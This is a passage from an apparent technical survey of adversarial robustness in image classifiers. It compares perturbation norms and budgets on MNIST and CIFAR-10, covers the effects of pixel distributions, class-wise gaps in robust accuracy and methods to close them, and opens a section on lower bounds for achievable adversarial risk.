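The standard model loses almost all its accuracy by the time the perturbation budget reaches 0.25. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by little more than 1 on the 0–255 scale. The network trained with a budget of 0.5 loses accuracy much more slowly, but by 2.0 it also gets nearly every image wrong.

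The curves of the robust networks cross. At a budget of 0.5, the network trained at that budget does 1.5 percentage points better than the one trained at 1.0, but at a budget of 1.0 it does 12 points worse. Linear interpolation between the measured points puts the crossing near 0.55, just above the customary budget.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the standard model's accuracy is already 0% at 8/255. A ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 has 87.03% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy falls from 53.29% at 8/255 to 17.62% at 16/255. MadryLab did not tune its adversarial training and expects that tuning would add a few points.

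Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that the ranking of training methods can also change as the perturbation budget grows. They attacked small CIFAR-10 networks that shared the same architecture. The table gives robust accuracies in per cent, converted from their error rates. Maximum-margin regularisation is a training method that pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

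| Training | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Robust loss (KW) | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Maximum margin with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Maximum margin for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training is the best method at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and the worst of the four robust ones at 8/255. A paper could therefore present it as a success or a failure by choosing the budget. Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two sets of budgets with none in common, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every budget in the first set and the other does better at every budget in the second.

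Papers seldom report results for enough perturbation budgets to show whether two models' robustness curves cross. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 gave results for only one budget and 5 covered a wide range.

A curve can also suggest that a network has adapted too closely to its training budget. For an MNIST network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, Risse and colleagues found that the slope changes at about 0.1. This may be because training moved the decision boundary just far enough from many images to pass a test at 0.1, which a test at that budget alone would not detect.

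### Comparing budgets in different norms

Some researchers also test two norms that measure sparse changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all values, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values or pixels that change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses an ℓ1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10 alongside the two customary budgets. The table shows how large a perturbation within each budget can be in the other norms if pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

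| CIFAR-10 budget | Largest change to one value | Largest Euclidean length | Largest sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| ℓ1 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

The ℓ1 adversary could switch twelve values from 0 to 1, which gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of √12, or about 3.46. The same total change spread over all 3,072 values would move each by only about one step out of 255. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.3 can have a Euclidean length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4.

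For an image with n values, every perturbation δ satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

On CIFAR-10, a classifier's true robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lies between its robust accuracies at ℓ2 budgets of 1.74 and 0.031. This range is too wide to convert one result into the other. An ℓ2 certificate still gives a weak ℓ∞ guarantee. A proof that no ℓ2 perturbation up to 0.5 changes the label also covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255.

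A linear classifier shows why two networks can be equally robust in one norm and very different in another. An image's distance from its flat decision boundary depends on how the classifier spreads its weights. Suppose two such classifiers both require an ℓ2 change of 0.5 before they mislabel an image. The first gives equal weight to all 3,072 values in the image, so an ℓ∞ adversary can succeed by changing each value by only 2.3/255. The second uses a single value, which the adversary must change by 0.5, about 55 times as much.

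The best results on CIFAR-10 also differ considerably between the two usual perturbation budgets. The table uses Bunzel's figures, with accuracies in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

| | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust network, clean accuracy | 95.51 | 93.60 |
| Most robust network, robust accuracy | 87.28 | 75.28 |
| Most robust network, clean–robust gap | 8.23 | 18.32 |
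| Average clean accuracy | 91.79 (20 networks) | 87.49 (98 networks) |
| Average robust accuracy | 76.36 | 53.44 |

The top networks for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations both use MeanSparse. An adaptive attack lowered the ℓ∞ network's robust accuracy to 73.10%, so the ℓ2 network's robust accuracy, which was measured only with AutoAttack, may also be too high. Even so, robust accuracies are much higher for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞.

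On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is probably easier to resist than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Scionis and colleagues tested twelve networks trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, and ten of them were more accurate under the ℓ2 budget than under the ℓ∞ one.

### Perturbations absent from training

Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack and their own combination of minimum-norm attacks on 20 CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 test images. The table gives the lower of the two accuracies, in per cent, for eight of these networks. Each network is named after the researchers who trained it. With 1,000 images, the standard error is up to 1.6 percentage points.

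| Network | Trained for | ℓ1 12 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 4.7 | 58.6 | 51.0 |
| Engstrom, ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 26.2 | 70.3 | 29.6 |
| Rade, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 4.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| Rade, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 43.1 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| Wang | ℓ∞ | 10.4 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Jiang | ℓ1 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.5 |
| Maini | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3 | 58.9 | 35.5 |
| Zhong | ℓ0 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

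The first two pairs are the most informative because each compares two networks of the same type. Training for ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ raised ℓ2 accuracy by about 12 points in both pairs and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 21 and 13 points. It also greatly raised ℓ1 accuracy, which neither network was trained for. The ℓ∞ networks had almost no robustness to the sparser ℓ1 perturbations.

Robustness to ℓ0 perturbations carried over least. Zhong's network ranked first under ℓ0 attacks but failed on every image at the customary ℓ∞ budget.

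Training can also cover several norms at once. For example, the trainer can attack each image in every norm and use the perturbation that gives the highest loss. With three norms, the attacks take about three times as much computation. Maini's network, which was trained for three norms, had much more balanced results than the ℓ∞ networks, but it did worse than Jiang's in ℓ1 and far worse than the ℓ∞ networks in ℓ∞.

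If an adversary can choose the norm separately for each image, a network's robust accuracy is at most the lowest figure in its row, and it may be lower because different images can fail in different norms. This upper limit is 35.5% for Maini's network and 43.1% for Rade's ℓ2 network, so a network trained for ℓ2 alone may be the better choice even against all three norms. Comparing them isn't a fair test of the training methods, because the two networks differ in more than the norms they were trained for.

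The small networks of Risse and colleagues allow a closer comparison because they share an architecture. The version of maximum-margin training designed for all norms had 9% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 16% for the version that targeted ℓ∞ and added adversarial training. The ℓ∞ version was also more robust to ℓ2 perturbations over the whole range of budgets. Covering more norms brought no benefit in either of the two norms tested, though the all-norm version's lack of adversarial training may explain part of the difference.

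Scionis and colleagues also compare whole curves. They build an ideal curve by taking, for each image, the result of whichever network withstands the largest perturbation. A network's score is the area under its curve as a percentage of the area under the ideal curve. A network from Gowal and colleagues ranks first of 20 under ℓ∞ with 87.7%, but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2.

The score can rank two networks differently than a test at a single budget does. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Wang's network leads Maini's by more than 11 points, but their curves cross at a larger budget. Over the whole curve, Maini's network is slightly ahead, 60.4% to 59.5%. The score removes the need to choose a budget, but it gives weight to very large perturbations, including any that would change what a person sees in the image. Someone who cares only about small perturbations would have good reason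 to prefer Wang's network.

### Why MNIST tolerates a budget of 0.3

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual budget on CIFAR-10, but adversarially trained networks are still much more accurate on MNIST. Part of the reason is that MNIST images are nearly black and white, so a classifier can set every pixel value below 0.5 to 0 and every other value to 1 before classifying the digit. A change of up to 0.3 cannot move a pixel across 0.5 if it starts below 0.2 or above 0.8, so thresholding removes the perturbation from these pixels completely. Only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, most of them at the edges of strokes, can cross the threshold.

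Thresholding pixels at 0.5 is much less effective against ℓ2 perturbations than against ℓ∞ ones. Flipping a blank pixel takes a change of 0.5, so an adversary with an ℓ2 budget B can flip about 4B² pixels. With B = 8.4, the largest Euclidean length of an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.3, it can flip about 282 of the 784 pixels. An ℓ∞ adversary limited to 0.3 cannot flip any pixel that starts fully black or white.

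In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) tested a version of MNIST with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1, which hardly changes how the digits look to a person. Rounding made robustness much easier to prove. Using a certified training method, they obtained a network with 97.65% clean accuracy and a proven upper limit of 3.00% on its adversarial risk for perturbations of up to 0.3. The same method gave a limit of 37.70% on the original digits.

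### Changing the pixel values and keeping the content

Ding and colleagues then moved the two datasets towards each other. They smoothed the MNIST digits, which adds grey pixels around the strokes, and they pushed the CIFAR-10 values towards 0 and 1. For the second change, called saturation, they replaced each value x with

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}$$

Saturation with p = 2 leaves the image unchanged. At p = 8, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes about 0.83, and as p grows without limit, every value other than 0.5 approaches 0 or 1. The objects remain recognisable even at high saturation.

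For each version, Ding and colleagues trained a standard model and an adversarially trained one from scratch and tested both on images altered in the same way. The attacks used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Results are given in per cent.

| Dataset version | Standard model, clean accuracy | Adversarially trained, clean accuracy | Adversarially trained, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
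| MNIST, rounded to 0 and 1 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, smoothing level 5 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, smoothing level 8 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
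| CIFAR-10, only 0 and 1 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

From the original CIFAR-10 to p = 16, the standard model's clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points, while robust accuracy rose by 36.2. At p = 16, the adversarially trained network mislabelled 20.1% of the unmodified images, and the attack added only 0.5 points to its error. When pixel values were limited to 0 and 1, the standard model also lost a lot of accuracy, probably because the images no longer contained enough information.

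Ding and colleagues used PGD with 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, so a stronger attack would probably lower the robust accuracies, but this is unlikely to account for a 36-point difference.

Ordinary accuracy is less sensitive because a classifier can first undo any reversible change to the pixels. This doesn't protect robust accuracy, because the adversary's budget stays fixed while the image changes. For example, halving the contrast of a black-and-white digit changes its pixel values from 0 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.75. A person could still read it easily, but an adversary with a budget of 0.3 can now turn the whole image a uniform grey, which is impossible with the original.

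Ding and colleagues tested two other explanations for the effect of saturation. One is that pixel values near 0 or 1 have less room to move, so the adversary has fewer perturbations to choose from. The volume of the allowed set shrinks by a factor of about 2²⁹⁹⁰ between the original and the fully saturated CIFAR-10 images. But when they removed this restriction by letting the attack go outside the range from 0 to 1, robust accuracy at p = 8 stayed at 78.1%, so the smaller volume doesn't explain the improvement.

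Thresholding fits one experiment better than the other explanation, that saturation moves images of different classes further apart. Such distances do correlate with robust accuracy. But when Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original and rounded digits until both had the same distance between classes as digits at smoothing level 3, robust accuracy still differed. It was 91.3% for the smoothed digits, 94.6% for the original ones and 98.6% for the rounded ones. The rounded digits then had values of about 0.09 and 0.91, and a change of 0.3 still cannot push either across 0.5.

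Photographs vary in brightness because of exposure and camera settings. Ding and colleagues brightened and darkened CIFAR-10 images by raising each pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4. The standard models' accuracy hardly changed, but robust accuracy varied considerably. Robust accuracy measured on CIFAR-10 may therefore not carry over to photographs of the same objects taken in different light.

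The pixel distribution may not explain the whole difference between the datasets. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, blended MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs in equal parts. Some networks learned to name the digit and others the object. For each network they calculated

$$R = \frac{1}{0.3\,f(0)}\int_0^{0.3} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

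where f(ε) is the accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of ε. Dividing by the clean accuracy f(0) allows comparisons between networks that start at different levels. They found that both the images and the task affected the result. But Kunhardt and colleagues used only the single-step attack, and on some CIFAR-10 networks its measured accuracy rose again at larger budgets, so it must have missed adversarial examples.

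### Budgets that can change the true label

An ℓ2 budget of 8.4 would be too large for MNIST. Ding and colleagues measured the distance from digits to their nearest neighbours in other classes. Their figures imply that this distance averages about 7.3 for the digits closest to another class. An adversary with a budget of 8.4 could replace many of these with real images of other digits.

An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.3 can almost never turn one MNIST test image into another. Two different images nearly always have at least one pixel that is close to black in one and close to white in the other, so their ℓ∞ distance is close to 1. But the adversary may still be able to change how a person reads the digit by adding a faint stroke.

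In the earlier example of the open-topped 4, the adversary can draw a line with a value of 0.3 across the top and lower the ink in the rest of the digit from 1 to 0.7. The new line is then a little less than half as dark as the old ones, and some people might read the digit as a 9. A classifier that thresholds at 0.5 removes the new line and still classifies the image as a 4. If the gap already contains grey pixels at 0.25, the adversary can raise them to 0.55, which closes the top even after thresholding.

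On MNIST, the best certified networks provably keep the same label for about 94% of the test images under every change of up to 0.3. If any of those changes would make people see a different digit, the label still stays the same. High certified accuracy at 0.3 can therefore partly reflect insensitivity to strokes that change the digit.

On CIFAR-10, the human check by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that an attack on a very robust network can change the correct label of some images even at 8/255. Such changes should be at least as common at 16/255. As the allowed perturbation grows, robust accuracy therefore becomes less informative about whether a classifier behaves sensibly.

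### Random instead of worst-case perturbations

Probabilistic robustness considers random perturbations instead of the worst case. An image counts as robust if a perturbation drawn at random from the allowed set makes the classifier wrong with probability at most some tolerance, such as 1%. With a tolerance of zero, this measure differs from the adversarial one only in ignoring errors that occur with probability zero.

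The two measures can give opposite results in high dimensions. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of the 3,072 values in an image a weight of the same size w, positive or negative. An ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε can lower the margin by 3,072wε. If each value instead changes by an independent random amount between −ε and ε, the margin changes with a standard deviation of wε√(3,072/3) = 32wε. If an image's margin is a tenth of what the adversary can remove, the adversary succeeds easily, but a random perturbation would have to lower the margin by 9.6 standard deviations to cause an error, which has a probability below one in 10²⁰. The image counts as an error in the adversarial risk but as robust under any practical tolerance.

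Probabilistic robustness is also easier to measure, because random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of q(x) that doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. If 10,000 random perturbations of an image cause no errors, q(x) is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. Probabilistic robustness is a suitable measure when the disturbance comes from a noisy sensor. It offers little reassurance against someone who can search for the worst perturbation, because even if q(x) is one in 10²⁰, gradient-based attacks may need only a few steps to find a perturbation that causes an error.

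## How robust accuracy differs between classes

A published adversarial risk is an average over classes that can differ widely. The risk for class k counts only images whose correct label is k:

$$R_\varepsilon(f;k) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\,\Big|\,y=k\Big], \qquad R_\varepsilon(f)=\sum_k \pi_k\,R_\varepsilon(f;k)$$

Here π_k is the share of images in class k. On CIFAR-10 every share is one tenth, so the overall risk is the unweighted average of the ten class risks. If a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy on cats rose by ten percentage points and nothing else changed, its overall robust accuracy would rise by only one point. The MNIST test set has between 892 and 1,135 images of each digit, so its shares are nearly equal.

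With 1,000 test images per CIFAR-10 class, the standard error for a class at 50% accuracy is 1.6 percentage points. If all ten classes were equally robust, chance alone would typically put about five points between the best and the worst, and the lowest measured accuracy would be about 2.4 points below the true value on average. This bias matters little when one class is far behind the others.

### The ten CIFAR-10 classes

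Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained one PreActResNet-18 in the standard way and another with adversarial training. They attacked both networks with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The standard model misclassified every attacked image. The other results are accuracies in per cent, converted from error rates.

| Class | Standard model, clean | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, robust |
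|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 96.0 | 88.3 | 55.1 |
| Automobile | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |
| Bird | 93.6 | 76.7 | 31.6 |
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
| Deer | 93.9 | 79.2 | 25.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 |
| Frog | 94.9 | 87.4 | 48.5 |
| Horse | 94.8 | 90.2 | 53.0 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 |
| Truck | 95.7 | 90.5 | 57.7 |
| Average | 94.2 | 83.8 | 44.7 |
| Best minus worst | 9.5 | 28.7 | 48.4 |

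Adversarial training tripled the spread in clean accuracy across classes, and attacking the adversarially trained model widened the spread to 48 percentage points. Attacking the standard model removed the spread.

The six animal classes make up 60% of the images but account for 71% of the errors under attack and 81% of the clean accuracy that the network lost compared with the standard model. Frogs and horses, however, are closer in robust accuracy to the vehicles than to the other animals. Birds, cats, deer and dogs account for more than half of all errors under attack.

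A class with higher clean accuracy can have lower robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network labels more unmodified deer than dogs correctly, but fewer under attack, because its boundary error is 53.9 percentage points for deer and 39.5 for dogs. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) illustrates how this can happen with two classifiers that both label every point correctly, but one has a boundary much closer to one class.

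In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an adversarially trained ResNet-56 averaged 78.9% clean and 48.8% robust accuracy, and its weakest class was about 30 points below average on both measures. With standard training, the network averaged 92.9% clean accuracy, and its weakest class was about 9 points lower. Benz and colleagues also compared the pattern of class accuracies between standard networks of different designs, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 for identical patterns. The similarity was above 0.93 for every pair on CIFAR-10, and above 0.97 when only the optimiser or its settings changed. The low accuracy on cats therefore seems to come mainly from the dataset.

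The order of the weakest classes is less certain. Xu and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 22.8% for cats and 24.5% for deer on a larger network, a WRN-28, and the difference is less than one standard error.

### Stronger attacks hurt the weakest classes most

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, tested four defences against five attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Cats had the lowest accuracy and automobiles the highest in all twenty combinations of defence and attack. But two of the attacks used only 200 images per class, and in one case the model classified just one fewer cat image correctly than bird images.

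With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under PGD was 16.2 points lower on cats and 9.6 points lower on automobiles than under a single-step gradient attack. The accuracy gap between the two classes was 46.3 points under PGD, but only 19.4 points when the attack used adversarial images made for a standard model. Weak attacks therefore overstate robust accuracy most for the weakest class.

Even PGD can do this when a network spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes, because the cross-entropy gradient then pushes the image towards all nine wrong classes at once. Tian and colleagues multiplied the logits by a constant before computing the loss, which concentrates the attack on the most likely wrong classes. The table compares this rescaled PGD with ordinary PGD. TRADES is the balanced loss of Zhang and colleagues, MART gives more weight to images the network already mislabels,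 and HE normalises the features and weights in the last layer. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Defence | Overall, PGD | Overall, rescaled | Automobile, PGD | Automobile, rescaled | Cat, PGD | Cat, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.1 | 51.8 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 25.3 | 25.2 |
| TRADES | 56.3 | 54.6 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 29.4 | 26.2 |
| MART | 58.2 | 54.3 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 35.4 | 26.3 |
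| HE | 60.7 | 50.4 | 79.3 | 71.8 | 34.5 | 17.6 |

Under ordinary PGD, MART seemed to improve accuracy on cats by ten points over adversarial training. Under the rescaled attack, its advantage was about one point, well within sampling error. HE was nine points ahead of adversarial training on cats under ordinary PGD but nearly eight points behind under the rescaled attack.

### MNIST digits

The spread on MNIST is much smaller. Tian and colleagues trained a four-layer network at a budget of 0.3 and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD. Overall robust accuracy was above 95%, and the best and worst digits were 6.0 points apart. With about 1,000 images per digit, chance would produce a gap of around two points, so some digits are probably less robust than others. Their standard model's clean accuracy differed by 0.98 points between the best and worst digits, about what chance would produce.

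In Benz and colleagues' standard MNIST networks, class 10 remained the weakest late in training. This is presumably the digit 9, since they seem to count classes from 1, numbering CIFAR-10's cats as class 4. The class patterns of their two MNIST architectures had a cosine similarity of only 0.64, lower than on CIFAR-10. Small differences between digits and sampling error could both explain the weaker agreement.

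### Where the attacks lead

Tian and colleagues recorded the label that a robust network gave to each of the 1,000 cat images, before and after the rescaled attack.

| Label given | Unmodified | Under attack | Share of errors, unmodified (%) | Share of errors, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 | – | – |
| Dog | 88 | 254 | 30 | 34 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 | 22 | 19 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 | 13 | 15 |
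| Bird | 43 | 82 | 15 | 11 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 | 5 | 7 |
| Any of the four vehicles | 42 | 97 | 14 | 13 |

The attack produced two and a half times as many errors, but distributed them among the wrong classes in almost the same proportions. It seems to push cat images across the decision boundaries they were already likely to cross. These are only the labels the attack happened to reach, and it may be possible to change the same image to other wrong labels too.

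Confusions between classes tend to run in both directions, as with cats and dogs, automobiles and trucks, and airplanes and ships. To test how much of the cats' weakness comes from dogs, Tian and colleagues removed all dogs from the training set and trained the network again. The attack had made the original network classify 200 cats as dogs. Under attack, the retrained network classified 119 of these correctly and 81 incorrectly. Similarity to dogs therefore explains a good part of the weakness, but even without dogs as a class, many cats are still close to another wrong class.

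Backgrounds may also affect a class's robust accuracy. The cat images that best withstood the attack had plain white backgrounds, so Tian and colleagues replaced the background of every cat image with white. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, and clean accuracy from 71.0% to 74.2%. Some of this gain may not be specific to cats, since Ding and colleagues found that pushing pixel values towards 0 and 1 raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 generally.

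A related experiment used MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds. Under attack, the classifier mostly confused digits with others that shared their background. The attack's budget was 0.5, which is enough to turn any image into the same grey, so the experiment shows which confusions PGD finds but doesn't measure how robust the digits are.

### A model with one easy and one hard class

Xu and colleagues explain the growing spread with two equally common classes. Each image has d features. In the easy class, every feature has a normal distribution with mean −η and standard deviation σ. In the hard class, the mean is η and the standard deviation is Kσ, with K greater than 1. All features are equally informative, so the best linear classifier adds them up and compares the sum with a threshold. Choosing the threshold that minimises the total clean error gives these class errors:

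$$R_{\text{easy}} = \Phi\big(A - K\sqrt{A^2+q}\big), \qquad R_{\text{hard}} = \Phi\big(\sqrt{A^2+q} - KA\big)$$

$$A = \frac{2\sqrt{d}\,\eta}{(K^2-1)\,\sigma}, \qquad q = \frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1}$$

Φ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. Since q is positive, the hard class always has the higher error.

An ℓ∞ adversary does the most damage by moving every feature by ε towards the other class. The classifier with the lowest adversarial risk therefore uses the threshold that is best for class centres at −(η − ε) and η − ε.

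In this example, the classifier uses a single feature. The easy class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class is centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. An adversary can shift the feature by up to 1. The classifier assigns the hard label to values above the threshold. Errors are in per cent.

| Classifier | Threshold | Clean error, easy | Clean error, hard | Adversarial risk, easy | Adversarial risk, hard |
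|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.34 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| Robust | 0.24 | 1.3 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 35.2 |

Before the attack, points from the hard class are more than twice as common at the midpoint, 0, as points from the easy class. After the adversary moves the centres to −1 and 1, points from the easy class are about 1.4 times as common there. Assigning the midpoint to the easy class then causes fewer errors in total. The average adversarial risk falls from 25.3% to 23.0%, but the hard class's risk rises.

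The model predicts that the easy class gains clean accuracy, but all ten CIFAR-10 classes lost some. Xu and colleagues therefore add many weak features to the model, with means closer to zero than ε, so an adversary can reverse them. A standard classifier uses these features and a robust one does not. Both classes then lose clean accuracy, and the hard class loses more.

This version fits the absolute changes. Clean error rose by 23.5 percentage points for cats and 4.3 for automobiles. But it grew by a factor of 3.1 for cats and 3.4 for automobiles, and the factor for the other classes ranged from 1.8 to 3.6 and was not generally lower for the easy ones. The measurements would also fit the simpler account that adversarial training multiplies the error of every class by a broadly similar factor.

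A class's difficulty for a standard model also imperfectly predicts how much adversarial training will raise its error. Standard training left clean errors of 6.1% for deer and 5.2% for horses, a difference within sampling error. Adversarial training raised those errors by 14.7 points for deer and 4.6 for horses. A single measure of a class's spread doesn't capture which other classes resemble it, and Tian and colleagues' experiment without the dog class suggests that this resemblance matters.

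### Raising the weakest class

The simplest remedy is to give the weak classes more weight in the training loss. After each pass through the training data, Benz and colleagues raised a class's weight by 0.05 if its accuracy was below average and lowered it by 0.05 otherwise. On their adversarially trained network, robust accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points, but average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2% and average clean accuracy from 78.9% to 75%. The gap between the weakest class and the robust average shrank from about 30 points to about 15, but more than half of that reduction came from the fall in the average.

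Xu and colleagues had better results by treating natural and boundary error separately. Their method, Fair Robust Learning, starts from an adversarially trained network and checks each class on held-out training images. If a class's error is too far above the average, one version gives that class more weight, and another enlarges its training budget, up to 16/255. These are their results for CIFAR-10, with accuracies in per cent.

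| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.5 | 66.2 | 43.6 | 17.3 |
| TRADES, stronger robustness setting | 80.4 | 60.9 | 50.7 | 22.4 |
| Larger weights | 84.0 | 77.5 | 42.4 | 26.7 |
| Larger budgets | 83.1 | 75.1 | 48.1 | 24.5 |
| Both | 83.0 | 73.2 | 47.3 | 30.5 |

The averages for plain adversarial training differ by about a point from those calculated from the class-by-class results above. Using both changes raised the worst class's robust accuracy by 13 points and lowered average clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Average robust accuracy also rose, probably because of the larger training budgets. Weighting alone has a limit. When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to the boundary error of deer, that error fell, but natural error on deer rose.

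Other methods use the relations between classes. Tian and colleagues relaxed the TRADES robustness penalty for dogs only. Robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 33.6%, but accuracy on dogs fell further, from 43.0% to 34.1%. *DAFA* (2024) shifts weight to a hard class from similar classes, taking more from the easier ones. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) tries to balance both the classes that attacks start from and the classes they lead to.

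Xu and colleagues measured their gains only with PGD, and the MART results above are a reason to treat such gains with caution. Some later work uses AutoAttack. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) claims higher worst-class accuracy with little or no loss of average accuracy. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that its method had the lowest variance between classes under AutoAttack and two other attacks. Under PGD, accuracy rose for cats and deer and fell slightly for some of the stronger classes. So robust accuracy can apparently be made more even across classes under AutoAttack too, although this doesn't confirm the 13-point improvement that Xu and colleagues reported.

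The variance in robust accuracy between classes is a poor measure of success on its own, because it is zero for a network that fails on every image. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) divides the standard deviation between classes by the average robust accuracy, and also reports the accuracy of the worst class. For CIFAR-100, which has only 100 test images per class, it instead reports the average accuracy of the worst 10% of classes.

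### Certificates for the weakest class

Certified accuracy also differs between classes. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks for randomised smoothing with a penalty based on the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier mistakes each class for each of the others. They prove that the worst class's error is at most a multiple of this eigenvalue plus a term that depends on the network and the amount of training data. The table gives certified accuracies in per cent for noise with σ = 0.25, with a network from Cohen and colleagues as the starting point.

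| ℓ2 budget | Overall, before | Overall, after | Worst class, before | Worst class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 42 | 48 |
| 0.25 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 32 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 20 | 24 |

Jin and colleagues tested only 50 images per class, so the largest gain, ten points, amounts to five images. The standard error of a worst-class figure near 40% is about 7 points. Comparing the networks on the same images reduces this error, but even if only those five images had changed, all five would change in the same direction by chance one time in sixteen. The penalised network did at least as well as the unpenalised one on the worst class at every budget they tried, but these results come from the same few images, so they aren't independent.

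Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, compared 17 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench that were trained for ℓ2 robustness. Their score is based on how much more confidence a network gives to the correct class than to the strongest wrong one. Cats had the lowest score in 13 networks and dogs in the other 4. Automobiles had the highest score in 10.

The scores are better evidence of which classes are weak than of any certified distance. Shah and colleagues describe the score as a certified lower bound on the ℓ2 perturbation needed to change a label, assuming that a generative model represents the data well. But dividing a network's logits by 2.7 lowered its average score from 0.465 to 0.330 without changing any of its decisions.

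They also conclude that class scores are less equal in more robust networks, because the difference between the highest and lowest class scores grows with the average. But their Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, is lower for the five networks with the highest average scores (0.105 to 0.142) than for the five with the lowest (0.192 to 0.327). The weakest class scores at least 0.218 in the first group and at most 0.047 in the second.

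## The lowest adversarial risk any classifier could reach

The adversarial risks reported so far are for particular networks. They could be high because current training methods are poor, or because images of different classes lie so close together that no classifier could do much better. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have calculated the lowest achievable risk, the smallest adversarial risk any classifier could have for a given set of images, norm and budget.

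### When an adversary can make two images identical

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) starts from two images of different classes, such as a cat and a dog, that are at most 2ε apart. An adversary with budget ε can move both to their midpoint. The classifier then receives the same image in both cases and has to give it a single label, so it misclassifies at least one of the two.

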